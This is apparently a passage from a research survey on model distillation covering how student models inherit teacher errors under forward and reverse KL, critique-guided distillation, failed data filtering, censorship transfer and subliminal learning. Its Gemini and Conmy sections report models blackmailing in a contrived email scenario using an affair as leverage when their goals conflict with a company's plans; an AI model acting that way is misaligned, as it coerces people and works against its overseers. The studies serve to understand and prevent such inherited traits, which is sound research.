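The teacher is as biased in the fourth round as in the first, but by then it is underestimating a tiny error instead of the whole answer. The process settles only when the teacher detects no error, which for this teacher happens only when no error remains.

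Real labels contain noise, and a student that corrected every residual would eventually learn the noise too. Yamamoto and Wainwright therefore penalise overly complicated students and adjust the penalty to the amount of data. They prove that, for a class of problems they construct, the error of a student trained this way shrinks towards zero with more labelled examples, at the fastest rate any method could guarantee. In one version of the problem, eight times as much data cuts the upper bound on squared error to a quarter of its previous value. On some of these problems, a student that matches the teacher's predictions cannot get below a certain error, whatever its penalty and however much data it has.

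In simulations under looser conditions, including some with small neural networks, the matching student again stopped improving while the residual-trained student continued to get better. Yamamoto and Wainwright report that experiments on image classification also support the theory.

To use this method, developers need some correct labels to calculate the student's errors. If they have plenty of labels for the right kind of input, they could train the student on those directly, so the method is most useful when the labelled examples differ from the cases the student will face. They also have to retrain the teacher in every round, which a customer of a closed model can't do.

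Some biases would survive even then. A teacher that can't detect a certain kind of error won't flag it, so the student will keep making that error.

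## One planted error under two training objectives

Most of the students discussed so far learned from text or labels that their teachers produced. In on-policy distillation, a student never sees an answer that its teacher wrote, but it can still pick up the teacher's mistakes. The speed at which it does this depends on how training measures the gap between the two models. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted one error in several teachers, then trained students on them using two such measures, forward KL and reverse KL.

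### How on-policy distillation works

In its usual form, a training step has four parts:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a response, drawing each token from its own probabilities.
2. The teacher processes the response and, at every position, computes the probability that it would have given to the student's token.
3. Each token gets a score, which is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
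4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable. The next step starts from the updated student.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.9, the score is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. If the teacher would have given it only 0.1, the score is −1.61.

Raising these scores on average amounts to reducing the reverse KL. If p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's, the two measures are

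reverse KL = Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)]

forward KL = Σ q(v) log[q(v)/p(v)]

where each sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose there are only two options, to end a list or to continue it. The teacher ends it with probability 0.2 and the student with probability 0.0007. Then

reverse KL = 0.0007 log(0.0007/0.2) + 0.9993 log(0.9993/0.8) ≈ 0.22

forward KL = 0.2 log(0.2/0.0007) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.9993) ≈ 0.95

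Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. But if the student's probability of ending the list fell further toward zero, forward KL would grow without limit, while reverse KL would stay below 0.23. Reverse KL therefore penalizes the student only lightly for missing something that the teacher sometimes does.

On-policy distillation can also use forward KL. Li and colleagues still have the student write the response, but at each position they draw one token from the teacher's probabilities and train the student towards it. The student therefore learns from the teacher how to continue text that the student itself wrote.

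### A list that ends one item early

The students had to score eight items, such as shopping search results, and return a list with one entry for each. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each teacher on example lists that had a one-in-five chance of stopping after the seventh item. The teachers then ended 19 to 22 per cent of their lists one item early. The students had learned from complete lists and made this mistake at most once in 808 samples.

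Each student then trained for 42 steps of 128 prompts. The two versions shared the starting student, the teacher, the prompts and the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model. The table shows how much the students' error rates rose, in percentage points:

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Rise with forward KL | Rise with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
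| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0% | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0% | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | 23.4 | 0 |

Reverse KL did change the students in other ways. It closed about 9 per cent of the gap between the Qwen3 student and its teacher outside the decision to end the list, mostly in the scores the student gave to items. At that decision, it closed less than 1 per cent of the gap, whereas forward KL closed 72 to 80 per cent.

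Even when the teacher ended 78 per cent of its lists early, students trained with reverse KL never did, while students trained with forward KL ended 63 per cent of theirs early. The pattern was the same when the planted error was a repeated item or a wrong number in a database query.

However, students trained with forward KL did not copy longer errors in full. One teacher sometimes replaced the seventh item's identifier with a made-up string of ten tokens. Its students learned to write false identifiers in about 12 per cent of samples, but they never wrote that string, because a student trains on the string's later tokens only after writing the earlier ones itself, which it hardly ever did. A student trained on the teacher's text would train on the whole string each time the teacher wrote it.

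### Why reverse KL slows a rare error

Let p now be the student's probability of making the error and q the teacher's. Training adjusts the student's log-odds, z = log[p/(1−p)], also written logit p. A small change in z changes p by p(1−p) times as much, so p barely changes when it is close to zero.

The slope of reverse KL with respect to p is logit p − logit q. Multiplying by p(1−p) gives its slope with respect to z. The slope of forward KL with respect to p is (p−q)/[p(1−p)], so the same multiplication cancels the denominator and leaves p − q. Training moves z down the slope at a rate set by the learning rate η. There is also a factor of 2, because each step moves the raw scores of both options, in opposite directions:

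reverse KL: dz/dt = 2ηp(1−p)(logit q − logit p)

forward KL: dz/dt = 2η(q−p)

For a teacher that makes the error 20 per cent of the time, the initial pushes are as follows, in multiples of η:

| Student's starting rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.008 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.064 | 0.38 |
| 3% | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

At the lowest starting rate, forward KL pushes almost 50 times as hard. At 10 per cent the difference is small.

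The factor p is easy to understand when only the tokens the student writes get a score. In a run of 5,376 responses, a student with a 0.07 per cent error rate would make the error about four times. (A larger sample later put the Qwen3 student's rate at 0.011 per cent, or less than one occurrence per run.) The teacher would score the error highly, but the student almost never writes it. Scoring every possible token at each position removes this element of chance but not the factor p, because reverse KL still weights each token by the student's probability.

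### Testing the explanation

If the explanation is right, strengthening the training signal at that one decision should be enough to transmit the error. Li and colleagues tested this with the version of reverse KL that scores every possible token. They examined the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training update. The decisions after the seventh item contributed about 0.1 per cent of the total gradient under reverse KL and 5 to 14 per cent under forward KL.

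They then enlarged the reverse-KL gradient at those decisions to the size it would have had under forward KL, without changing its direction or the gradient anywhere else. Qwen3 students ended the list early in 818 of 4,000 samples, up from 2 before the change. For Llama students, the count rose from zero to 584 of 2,424. Tripling the gradient at those decisions was enough to produce the error in 7 per cent of the Qwen3 students' samples.

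The opposite change, shrinking the forward-KL gradient at the decision to its reverse-KL size, stopped the error in Llama but only halved it in Qwen3. Training on other parts of the text must therefore also have pushed Qwen3 towards the error.

Smaller parameter changes do not explain why reverse KL raised the error rate less than forward KL. With a learning rate ten times as high, reverse KL changed the Qwen3 student's parameters slightly more than forward KL did, but raised the error rate by only 0.1 points, compared with 22.9 for forward KL. The short training run does not explain the difference either. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's samples, also for 42 steps and at the same learning rate, raised the rate by 10 points.

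The formulas predict which objective transmits the error, and where the student ends up, much better than they predict how long this takes. For Qwen3 students that already made the error in 1.3 per cent of samples, the predicted rise under reverse KL was 18.9 points and the actual rise was 19.8. But for a student that almost never made it, at the higher learning rate, the predicted rise was 9.3 points and the average over the first five runs was 0.1. The derivation treats the log-odds in each situation as a separate number that training can adjust, but in a real network all situations share parameters, so training on one also affects the others. Li and colleagues therefore make no claim about speed.

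### When the error spreads anyway

Both measures are smallest when the student matches its teacher, so reverse KL only delays the error. When Li and colleagues extended training from 42 to 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs came to make the error about as often as the teacher. The other five made it at most once in 800 samples. No run fell in between, so a developer who trains a student once could get either result. On the same task, two of eight Olmo runs and one of 24 Llama runs acquired the error.

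A student that already makes the error occasionally picks it up much faster. Qwen3's error rate rose by about 12 percentage points in 42 steps when it started at 0.11 per cent, but by only 1 point when it started at 0.05 per cent. The starting rate needed for a fast rise was higher for Qwen3.5-4B, somewhere between 0.09 and 0.33 per cent. A developer would have to check thousands of the student's responses before distillation to find rates this low, and would need to know which error to look for.

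A student that learns a common decision from its teacher can also pick up a rare one. Li and colleagues built a student that often continued past the eighth item but never stopped after the seventh. Under reverse KL, the student learned to stop, but with the faulty teacher it then stopped too early in 9 per cent of samples. A teacher without the error corrected the overrun just as well and passed on almost no early stopping. Li and colleagues think this kind of link may also help explain how on-policy distillation passes on hidden dispositions.

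Some developers use a setting called extrapolation, which pushes the student beyond the teacher, in the direction in which the teacher differs from the student's starting point. With extrapolation strength λ, the student's error rate moves towards a target given by

logit(target) = λ logit(teacher's rate) − (λ−1) logit(starting rate)

If a student starts at 1 per cent, its teacher is at 20 per cent and λ = 1.4, the target is 47 per cent. The Qwen3 students that started at 1.3 per cent ended at about 49 per cent. Extrapolation is meant to help a student surpass its teacher, but here it led the students to make the mistake more often than their teacher did.

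Ordinary tests can miss an inherited error because developers often test a model by always taking its most probable token, and an error with a probability of 20 per cent never appears that way. Qwen3 students trained with forward KL returned valid lists 99.7 per cent of the time in such tests, but ended about 13 per cent of their lists early when sampled. A model trained on those samples would still be exposed to the error.

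### The same delay for good techniques

The formulas apply equally to mistakes and to good techniques. Suppose a teacher uses a better technique 60 per cent of the time and the student uses it once in 10,000 attempts. By the same calculation, reverse KL's initial push towards the technique is about 600 times weaker than forward KL's. A developer who chooses reverse KL to keep out a teacher's rare errors may also keep the student from learning the better techniques that made the teacher worth using.

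This is an inference, since Li and colleagues tested only errors and say the question is open for useful behaviours. They cite two studies that point the same way. Piskorz and colleagues found that a teacher told to reason in Spanish passed this on to its student under forward KL but not under reverse KL. Gou and colleagues distilled what agents had learned from experience. Forward KL retained most of the benefit, while students trained with reverse KL performed about as well as if they had no experience to draw on. The two versions also used training text from different sources, so the direction of the KL may not be the only cause.

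Reverse KL can still teach a student a great deal. In a mathematics experiment with roughly 57 times the training budget, it raised a Qwen3 student's score on AIME 2024 from 12.5 to about 40 per cent. The student also picked up its teacher's phrases, however rarely it had used them at first. For phrases absent from 1,024 of its initial responses, it closed a median of 97 per cent of the gap to the teacher's rate. Many of these phrases were new combinations of familiar words, so the student may have needed only small changes to start using them. The delay may matter less for a skill that combines many familiar steps than for a technique that depends on one unfamiliar choice.

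A developer can add some forward KL to help a model learn rare techniques faster, but the model will also learn rare errors faster. In Li and colleagues' test, a mixture with only 5 per cent forward KL raised the error rate by almost 10 percentage points within 42 steps. The developer still needs a selection signal to separate good techniques from errors.

### Learning from a teacher that errs at random

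On-policy distillation may have another advantage when a task takes many steps. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a teacher that follows a good expert but makes a random error with probability η at each step (η here is not a learning rate). The student's goal is to match the expert rather than the noisy teacher.

If the student can learn only from complete demonstrations, the number it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. A teacher that errs on 5 per cent of steps completes 100 steps without an error 0.6 per cent of the time, and 200 steps 0.0035 per cent of the time. In the worst case, the student can learn nothing about later steps from a demonstration with an early error, so doubling the length from 100 to 200 steps multiplies the number of demonstrations required by about 170.

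If the student acts and queries the teacher at each step for the action it would take, the teacher's earlier errors no longer determine which situations come up. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of attempts then grows at most with the square of the task's length.

That proof assumes that the student knows how the teacher's errors arise. Sriraman and colleagues show that a student without this knowledge can still tell the errors from the expert's behaviour if the expert always has one right action and η(1+ρ) is below 1, where ρ is the largest share of the errors that any single wrong action can account for. This condition guarantees that the right action is the teacher's most probable one. It holds for the chess position in which 40 per cent of players find the best move and the rest scatter evenly over ten others, because 0.6 × 1.1 is 0.66. It fails when 45 per cent of players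 make the same mistake, because 0.6 × 1.75 is 1.05.

The experiments are less favourable to standard on-policy distillation. In one, small models had to add 31 numbers and report the remainder after division by 7, showing each intermediate step. The teacher had a 20 per cent chance of an error at each token, and everything it wrote after its first error was random. Supervised fine-tuning failed, as did standard on-policy distillation with either forward or reverse KL, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher.

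Sriraman and colleagues' own variant reached perfect accuracy. The main difference was that the student always chose its most probable token during training instead of sampling. This probably matters because a student that samples also reproduces the noise it learned from the teacher. With a 20 per cent chance of error at each step, it would complete 31 steps without a mistake about once in a thousand attempts, and the teacher provides no useful guidance after a mistake.

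In a second experiment, the noisy teacher solved none of the school mathematics problems, and only the reverse-KL version of the new method learned anything from it. The standard methods mostly worked with reliable teachers, so the new method's advantage is largely limited to very noisy teachers.

### Teachers that follow a student's mistakes

Sriraman and colleagues' theory assumes that the teacher's advice is equally reliable wherever the student ends up. This is doubtful for language models, because the teacher has to continue from the student's text, including its mistakes. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured the effect by cutting off a student's solutions to mathematics problems at various points and letting the teacher finish them.

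When the teacher continued a correct student solution, it reached the right answer at least 93 per cent of the time from every point. The paper then looked at 85 incorrect solutions to problems that the teacher usually solved by itself. The teacher was right 82 per cent of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29 per cent of the time when it continued from seven eighths of the way through the student's solution. In 35 per cent of cases it reached the same wrong answer as the student. A student that matched this teacher perfectly would learn to continue its own mistakes.

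The teacher could still identify many of those mistakes when asked. A second model judged that between 73 and 81 per cent of the errors the teacher flagged were real, and this share was about the same where the teacher rarely recovered as where it usually did. The test did not measure how many errors the teacher missed.

The paper's method, CriticOPD, uses this ability. When a solution is wrong, the teacher receives the correct answer and lists the student's errors with short corrections. The student keeps its text up to the last error, reads the critique and rewrites the rest. The teacher then scores the new text with the critique in view, while the student trains on it without the critique. The score for each token is

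A = log(teacher's probability, given the critique) − log(student's probability, without it)

The critique makes these scores much more informative. The paper compared continuations that corrected an error with continuations that carried on with it. The corrections scored 0.24 per token higher under ordinary scoring and 1.47 per token higher when the critique was included.

CriticOPD raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.7 per cent for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and from 34.8 to 38.9 per cent for a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The improvement depended on the critique, since students given only the correct answer before rewriting did worse than students trained with ordinary on-policy distillation, probably because they learned to state an answer without deriving it.

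The method also needs a correct answer for every problem, so it adds a selection signal that plain distillation lacks. It might help with rare techniques too, because a critique can prompt the student to write steps it would rarely write unaided. The paper includes no test of this.

### Choosing questions that the student can learn from

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Distill*, left the training objective alone and changed the questions. They used reinforcement learning to train a copy of the student to write questions on which the student and teacher disagree in a useful way. Each token of the student's answer receives a value

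s = min(δ/δ₀, 1) × ω

where δ is the forward KL between the two models over their most probable tokens, and δ₀ is a fixed scale. The factor ω is the probability that the teacher gives to the student's own leading candidates. If the teacher strongly prefers a token that isn't among them, ω is low and the disagreement counts for little.

This is because their version of on-policy distillation trains directly only on the tokens the student ranks as most likely. A technique that begins with any other token gets no direct training signal, whereas ordinary reverse KL would give it a small one. The generated questions therefore concentrate training on what the student can readily learn, and do little for techniques that begin with less likely tokens.

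The students improved in all six pairings that Sun and colleagues tested on mathematics and programming, though by very different amounts. These are average scores on six benchmarks:

| Student and subject | Before | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 25.7 | 46.2 | 48.4 |
| R1 student 1.5B, mathematics | 38.8 | 51.6 | 51.7 |
| R1 student 7B, mathematics | 58.1 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
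| Qwen3-4B, programming, 4B teacher | 28.7 | 39.6 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming, 30B teacher | 28.7 | 35.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 19.7 | 21.2 | 32.0 |

No student beat its teacher on average, but some did on individual benchmarks. For example, the Qwen3-4B student scored 35.9 on LiveCodeBench, while its 4-billion-parameter teacher scored 33.7. Unless the difference is noise, the imitation must have been imperfect in a way that happened to help. Sun and colleagues don't identify the cause. On a mathematics benchmark with 40 problems, a Qwen3-1.7B student trained on ordinary questions scored 71.1 and its teacher 57.5, so the cause isn't necessarily their choice of questions.

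The same Qwen3-4B student learned less from the 30-billion-parameter teacher than from the smaller one, even though the larger teacher was much better at programming. Further rounds with the larger teacher barely helped. The student's average on three programming benchmarks rose from 29.0 to 40.5 in the first round, then to 40.8 and 41.0 in the next two, while the teacher scored 55.6. Sun and colleagues suggest that the first round may have used up most of the disagreements the student could easily learn from.

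## Gemini's inherited quirks and why filtering did not remove them

A developer who knows that a teacher model has a bad habit can delete the answers that show it and train the student on the rest. In June 2026, a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally reported that this often works surprisingly badly. The team published the finding as an informal update, so the results are preliminary.

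An earlier update in the same series, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, explains why the team looked at supervised fine-tuning. It compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Both sets of versions had very similar scores on safety tests, so later training, such as reinforcement learning, apparently had little effect on them. One reader objected that this might only mean Google's later safety training was weak. The team doesn't extend the claim to other companies' models.

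### Three traits and how the team measured them

Gemini 3 Flash showed three unwelcome traits after supervised fine-tuning alone. The team tested for each one and had another model grade the responses:

- For doubt about the date, the team used 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. The score was the share of responses that questioned whether it really was 2026, either in the reasoning or in the answer.
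- For distress, the team repeatedly told the model that it was wrong. The grader rated the negative emotion in its replies from 0 to 10, and the score was the average.
- For blackmail, the team adapted a scenario in which a model that handles a company's email finds evidence of an affair and could use it as leverage. The score was the share of responses in which the model resorted to blackmail.

The team calls the blackmail scenario highly contrived, so the score says little about how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

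### The same prompts with different teachers

The two Gemini students that differed only in the source of their training answers were part of a larger comparison. The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's training data and prepared four sets of answers: the published Olmo set and one each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The team then trained a separate copy of the same pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

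Blackmail, like doubt about the date, depended on the teacher. It persisted when the student learned from Gemini's answers, but not when it learned from the Olmo set. Across the three students with a single named teacher, students tended to score higher on both tests when their teacher did. But the students doubted the date less than their teachers and blackmailed more, so the retention rate r for blackmail was above 1, at least over this single generation.

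The finished Olmo model rarely blackmails, but it also rarely notices the opportunity, so it may not be capable enough. That doesn't explain the behaviour of the Gemini student trained on the Olmo answers. It noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others, and when it did, it was the least likely to act on it.

Distress followed a different pattern, falling when the team replaced Gemini's usual training prompts with Olmo's. After that change, it hardly depended on the source of the answers. The distress may come from frustrated answers in Gemini's usual training data, or from a lack of examples that show how to take criticism. The pretrained model also matters, because Olmo showed much less distress than Gemini after both were trained on the same Olmo data.

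### Deleting prompts and replacing answers

The team next looked for the answers responsible. For 734 prompts, about 7 per cent of the data, the Gemini or the Olmo answer mentioned a date. For 540, about 5 per cent, one of the answers involved role-play. For each group, the team used Gemini's answers, used Olmo's answers, or deleted the prompts. It took the answers to all the other prompts from either Gemini or Olmo.

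The table shows whether the student had the trait. The pattern was the same for date prompts and doubt about the date as for role-play prompts and blackmail:

| Answers to all other prompts | Group answered by Gemini | Group answered by Olmo's teachers | Group deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Yes | Largely no | Yes |
| Olmo's | Yes | No | No |

Deleting every prompt in the group from a dataset of Gemini's answers would have left the trait almost unchanged, but replacing the answers to those prompts removed most of it.

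The date prompts mattered more than an average prompt. When the team mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random, doubt about the date rose smoothly with the proportion from Gemini, so replacing a random 7 per cent of Gemini's answers would have made little difference.

A student trained without the date prompts must still respond to dates, and it has learned how to respond only from Gemini's other answers. Replacement is a form of retraining because it gives the student hundreds of examples of a different response. It requires a second teacher without the trait.

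Deleting every example of a situation removes the good responses along with the bad. Keeping only correct solutions to mathematics problems is less likely to leave such a gap, because the student model still sees good solutions to similar problems.

Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails in the test because it readily plays roles, and that the student learns this readiness. But blackmail was harder to trace to particular prompts, because almost every group that the team tried affected the score. Blackmail increased even when only 89 prompts had Gemini's answers and the rest had Olmo's. Those 89 came from a safety dataset called WildGuardMix, and Gemini or Olmo's teachers had refused them. The blackmail scores were also noisier, so small differences between runs may not mean much. None of the other groups had more effect on doubt about the date than their size would predict.

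### Which explanations survive

Google DeepMind began with seven hypotheses. The change of teachers rules out pretraining alone as the cause of blackmail, as it did for doubt about the date. Another hypothesis was that the prompts don't show the student how to behave in the test, so it falls back on habits from pretraining. A third was that certain prompts have odd effects whatever the answer. Neither of these two alone can explain doubt about the date or blackmail, since both traits depended on which teacher answered the same prompts. A lack of guidance in the prompts could still explain distress.

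The results also count against subliminal learning as an explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters. In subliminal learning, unrelated data carries a trait between models that started from the same parameters.

Another possibility is that the training data leads the student to identify as Gemini and then behave as Gemini does in the student's pretraining texts. In its simplest form, this hypothesis predicts that all three traits appear together, but distress didn't follow the same pattern as the other two.

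Two explanations remain plausible. Gemini's other answers may contain mild versions of a trait that a filter doesn't recognise, such as a habit of questioning what the user says. Or the student may infer what kind of assistant would write such answers and adopt that assistant's other traits. Doubt about the date rises smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, which Google DeepMind sees as mild evidence for the second explanation. This pattern fits the first explanation just as well, because a larger share of Gemini answers would also contain more mild versions of the trait.

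*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a companion study by Rosser and Lee, supports the idea that models acquire an assistant's behaviours together. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples and examined seven behaviours, including bold type, a liberal political lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they used several methods to rank the examples by how much they seemed to contribute to it, then deleted the top 10 or 25 per cent and retrained the model.

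Filtering was generally no better than deleting examples at random, except when the targeted behaviour was refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2 per cent of examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting 10 per cent of the data, chosen to target this behaviour, did not reduce the model's use of them. Even removing all bold type from the training data did not change how many of the model's answers used it.

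The same methods worked when the cause of a behaviour was concentrated in one part of the data. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave in other areas too, with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers 18.7 per cent of the time. Deleting a random half of the data reduced this to 13.9 per cent, while deleting the half that a language model judged most harmful reduced it to zero.

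Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the seven behaviours, but not refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that the partly trained model already had most of them as part of a general assistant character that almost any fine-tuning data would bring out. This can't fully explain Gemini's doubt about the date, which disappeared when the training answers came from another source. Their results are rough because they used a cheaper version of Olmo's usual training. Their model gave usable assistant-like answers about half the time, compared with 98 per cent for the published model.

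### An open replication

In July 2026, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher working independently, repeated parts of the Gemini study with models that anyone can download. His teacher models answered 20,000 prompts of the kind used to train Olmo 3. He chose student models from different families than the teachers, which makes subliminal learning an unlikely explanation.

To study distress, he fine-tuned a pretrained 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers from Google's Gemma 3, after deleting all 1,011 answers in which a grader found even slight negative emotion. The student still averaged 0.68 out of 10 on his distress test, more than a comparison student trained on Llama's answers. When he combined several rounds of grading to delete almost twice as many answers, the average fell to 0.63, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Most of the distress was mild, with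 scores of 1 or 2.

Unlike in the Gemini study, distress here depended on the teacher. The two studies used different teachers, students and scoring, so their results don't directly conflict.

Conmy also tested whether the student was distressed because it identified as Gemma. He deleted every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or a related name. A student trained on the remaining answers no longer identified as Gemma but was just as distressed. This is further evidence against the hypothesis that a student acts out what it has read about its teacher.

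For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4, which blackmailed in nearly every run of the test. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already been through chat training. Conmy gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, and almost all of the increase in blackmail appeared under this condition:

| Nemotron's training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No Gemma answers | 4.7% |
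| All Gemma answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts answered by Qwen | 8.7% |

The 844 role-play prompts made up about 4 per cent of the data. Deleting them had no effect on the increase, but replacing Gemma's answers to them removed about four fifths of it. This closely matches the Gemini study's result, though the test is just as contrived.

Not every student learned to blackmail. The pretrained Qwen model blackmailed in at most 1 per cent of runs after learning from Gemma 4. It engaged with the scenario, and in one run it set aside the emails about the affair as personal. It is unclear why Nemotron learned to blackmail and Qwen did not. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model also showed no meaningful transfer, blackmailing in one of 30 runs, but it was probably too small for the test. Nearly half of its responses in this scenario degenerated into gibberish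 or stray formatting symbols.

Conmy could not study doubt about the date because none of the Gemma and Gemini models he checked showed it. One of them, the released Gemini 3 Flash, did not question the date in any of 64 summaries. He thinks his test may have been too small to detect a low rate, and he did not test the Pro models, one of which was the teacher in Google DeepMind's study.

### Censorship from data that hardly mentions China

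Conmy's most surprising result concerns censorship. The teacher, a Qwen chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, denied about 44 per cent of the documented facts when asked 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs. The student, the pretrained version of the small Llama model, denied about 1 per cent.

Another model searched the 20,000 training answers for content sensitive in China and flagged only four. After Conmy deleted those four, the student still denied about 35 per cent of the facts. He notes that follow-up work by other researchers may trace the denials to answers about politics in general, in which case the training data was more closely related to the denials than it looks.

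He then added 660 prompts about China to the original data. When Qwen answered them, the share of facts that the student denied rose to 48 per cent. When Gemma 3, which was more honest on these subjects, answered them, the share fell to about 5 per cent. Adding honest answers therefore reduced the denials, even though the original data contained almost nothing for a filter to delete.

These failures don't rule out that a more thorough filter could work, but other researchers got a similar result with agents. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), an extra filter removed only one of 1,200 rollouts, and transfer did not fall.

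### A case in which censorship did not transfer

CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells AI models to financial firms, reported the opposite result in the same month. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI (*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, 2026). The student model improved at financial reasoning but did not become more censored.

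They measured censorship with 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a subject that is sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the famine during the Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine known as the Holodomor. Models from four American companies scored each answer from 0 (uncensored) to 100. The difference within a pair shows whether a model avoids Chinese subjects in particular or difficult subjects in general. On the 76 pairs about core political topics, the average scores were:

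| Model | Chinese subjects | Matched subjects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

(The differences use only pairs with valid scores for both answers, so they don't always equal the gap between the averages.)

CTGT published this study alongside an advertisement for its own models. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the company sells distilled models, and its chief executive says that fear of inherited censorship makes potential customers hesitate. Its models don't use Chinese teachers, however, so it has no direct interest in showing that those teachers don't pass on censorship. Semafor also notes that the study covers only one pairing of models and doesn't establish why the censorship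 failed to transfer.

The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Conmy | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Student | Llama-3.2-3B, pretrained only | GPT-OSS-120B, a finished assistant |
| Training data | About 20,000 complete answers on general subjects | Short corrections to financial reasoning |
| Measure | Share of facts about China denied | Censorship compared with matched subjects |
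| Change in student | From about 1% to 35% | From +0.4 to −1.4 |

The training data is probably the most important difference. cgorlla, posting for the company in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, explained that the method inserts a hint where the student makes a mistake, then trains the student on about 100 tokens of the corrected continuation. A reader in the discussion quotes a passage from the report that mentions 176 on-policy training examples, or about 18,000 tokens at 100 tokens each. Gemma 3's answers to Conmy's 20,000 prompts came to about 18 million tokens. If Qwen's answers were of similar length, Conmy's student was trained on roughly a thousand times as much of its teacher's text.

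CTGT also trained with reverse KL, which in experiments with planted errors was slow to pass on behaviours that the student almost never showed. It trained another copy of GPT-OSS-120B on the model's own corrected reasoning, and that copy did as well at finance as the one taught by DeepSeek. The DeepSeek-taught copy may therefore have learned very little that was specific to DeepSeek, such as its censorship.

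The students also differed in their earlier training. A pretrained model has no settled way of answering questions, so its teacher's answers largely determine how it behaves as an assistant. GPT-OSS-120B already had its own way of answering questions about China, and a few financial corrections were unlikely to change that. However, earlier chat training doesn't reliably stop a student from picking up bad behaviour, since Nemotron had been through it and still learned to blackmail.

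The studies' different measures explain less of their disagreement. Conmy did not compare China with other countries, so some of the denials he counted could reflect a general tendency to deny facts. CTGT's comparison would miss a student that became equally evasive about every country, but the student's score on Chinese subjects did not rise.

Several readers of CTGT's post thought the result was obvious because the training data contained nothing sensitive about China. The company replied that it wanted to know whether censorship would pass through unrelated data, as Conmy's results suggest it can. cgorlla says CTGT had expected no transfer, partly because the teacher and student started from different parameters. cgorlla plans to repeat the test with a Chinese student such as Qwen.

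The French technology site LeMagIT noticed a similar lack of transfer in 2025. According to its article *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 declined to answer sensitive questions about Chinese history, while its students gave more or less factual answers. Florian Arthur, a data scientist the site interviewed, suggested that the distillation data didn't cover these subjects. The article adds that DeepSeek generated the data with an earlier version of R1, which might not have completed the training that taught it to avoid such questions. If so, the students' teacher may not have been fully censored.

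Training a model on honest answers may remove its censorship, whether or not that censorship was inherited. The American company Nous Research further trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on 52.8 million tokens. According to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22 to 1 per cent, and the model kept its ability to carry out tasks. These figures come from Nous Research's own evaluation.

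## Traits carried by unrelated data, over one generation and over ten

Conmy's filter found only four sensitive answers to delete. In an earlier experiment, Cloud, Le and colleagues passed a trait to student models through answers that contained only numbers, which they called subliminal learning. They released the work as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

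### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

The teacher in the main experiment was an ordinary chat model with a statement that it loved owls in its system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The teacher then continued number sequences. Given 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, it might answer 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. A filter removed the 23 to 38 per cent of answers that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Each student was the same model without the system prompt, trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers. After training, the students named owls more often when asked for their favourite animal.

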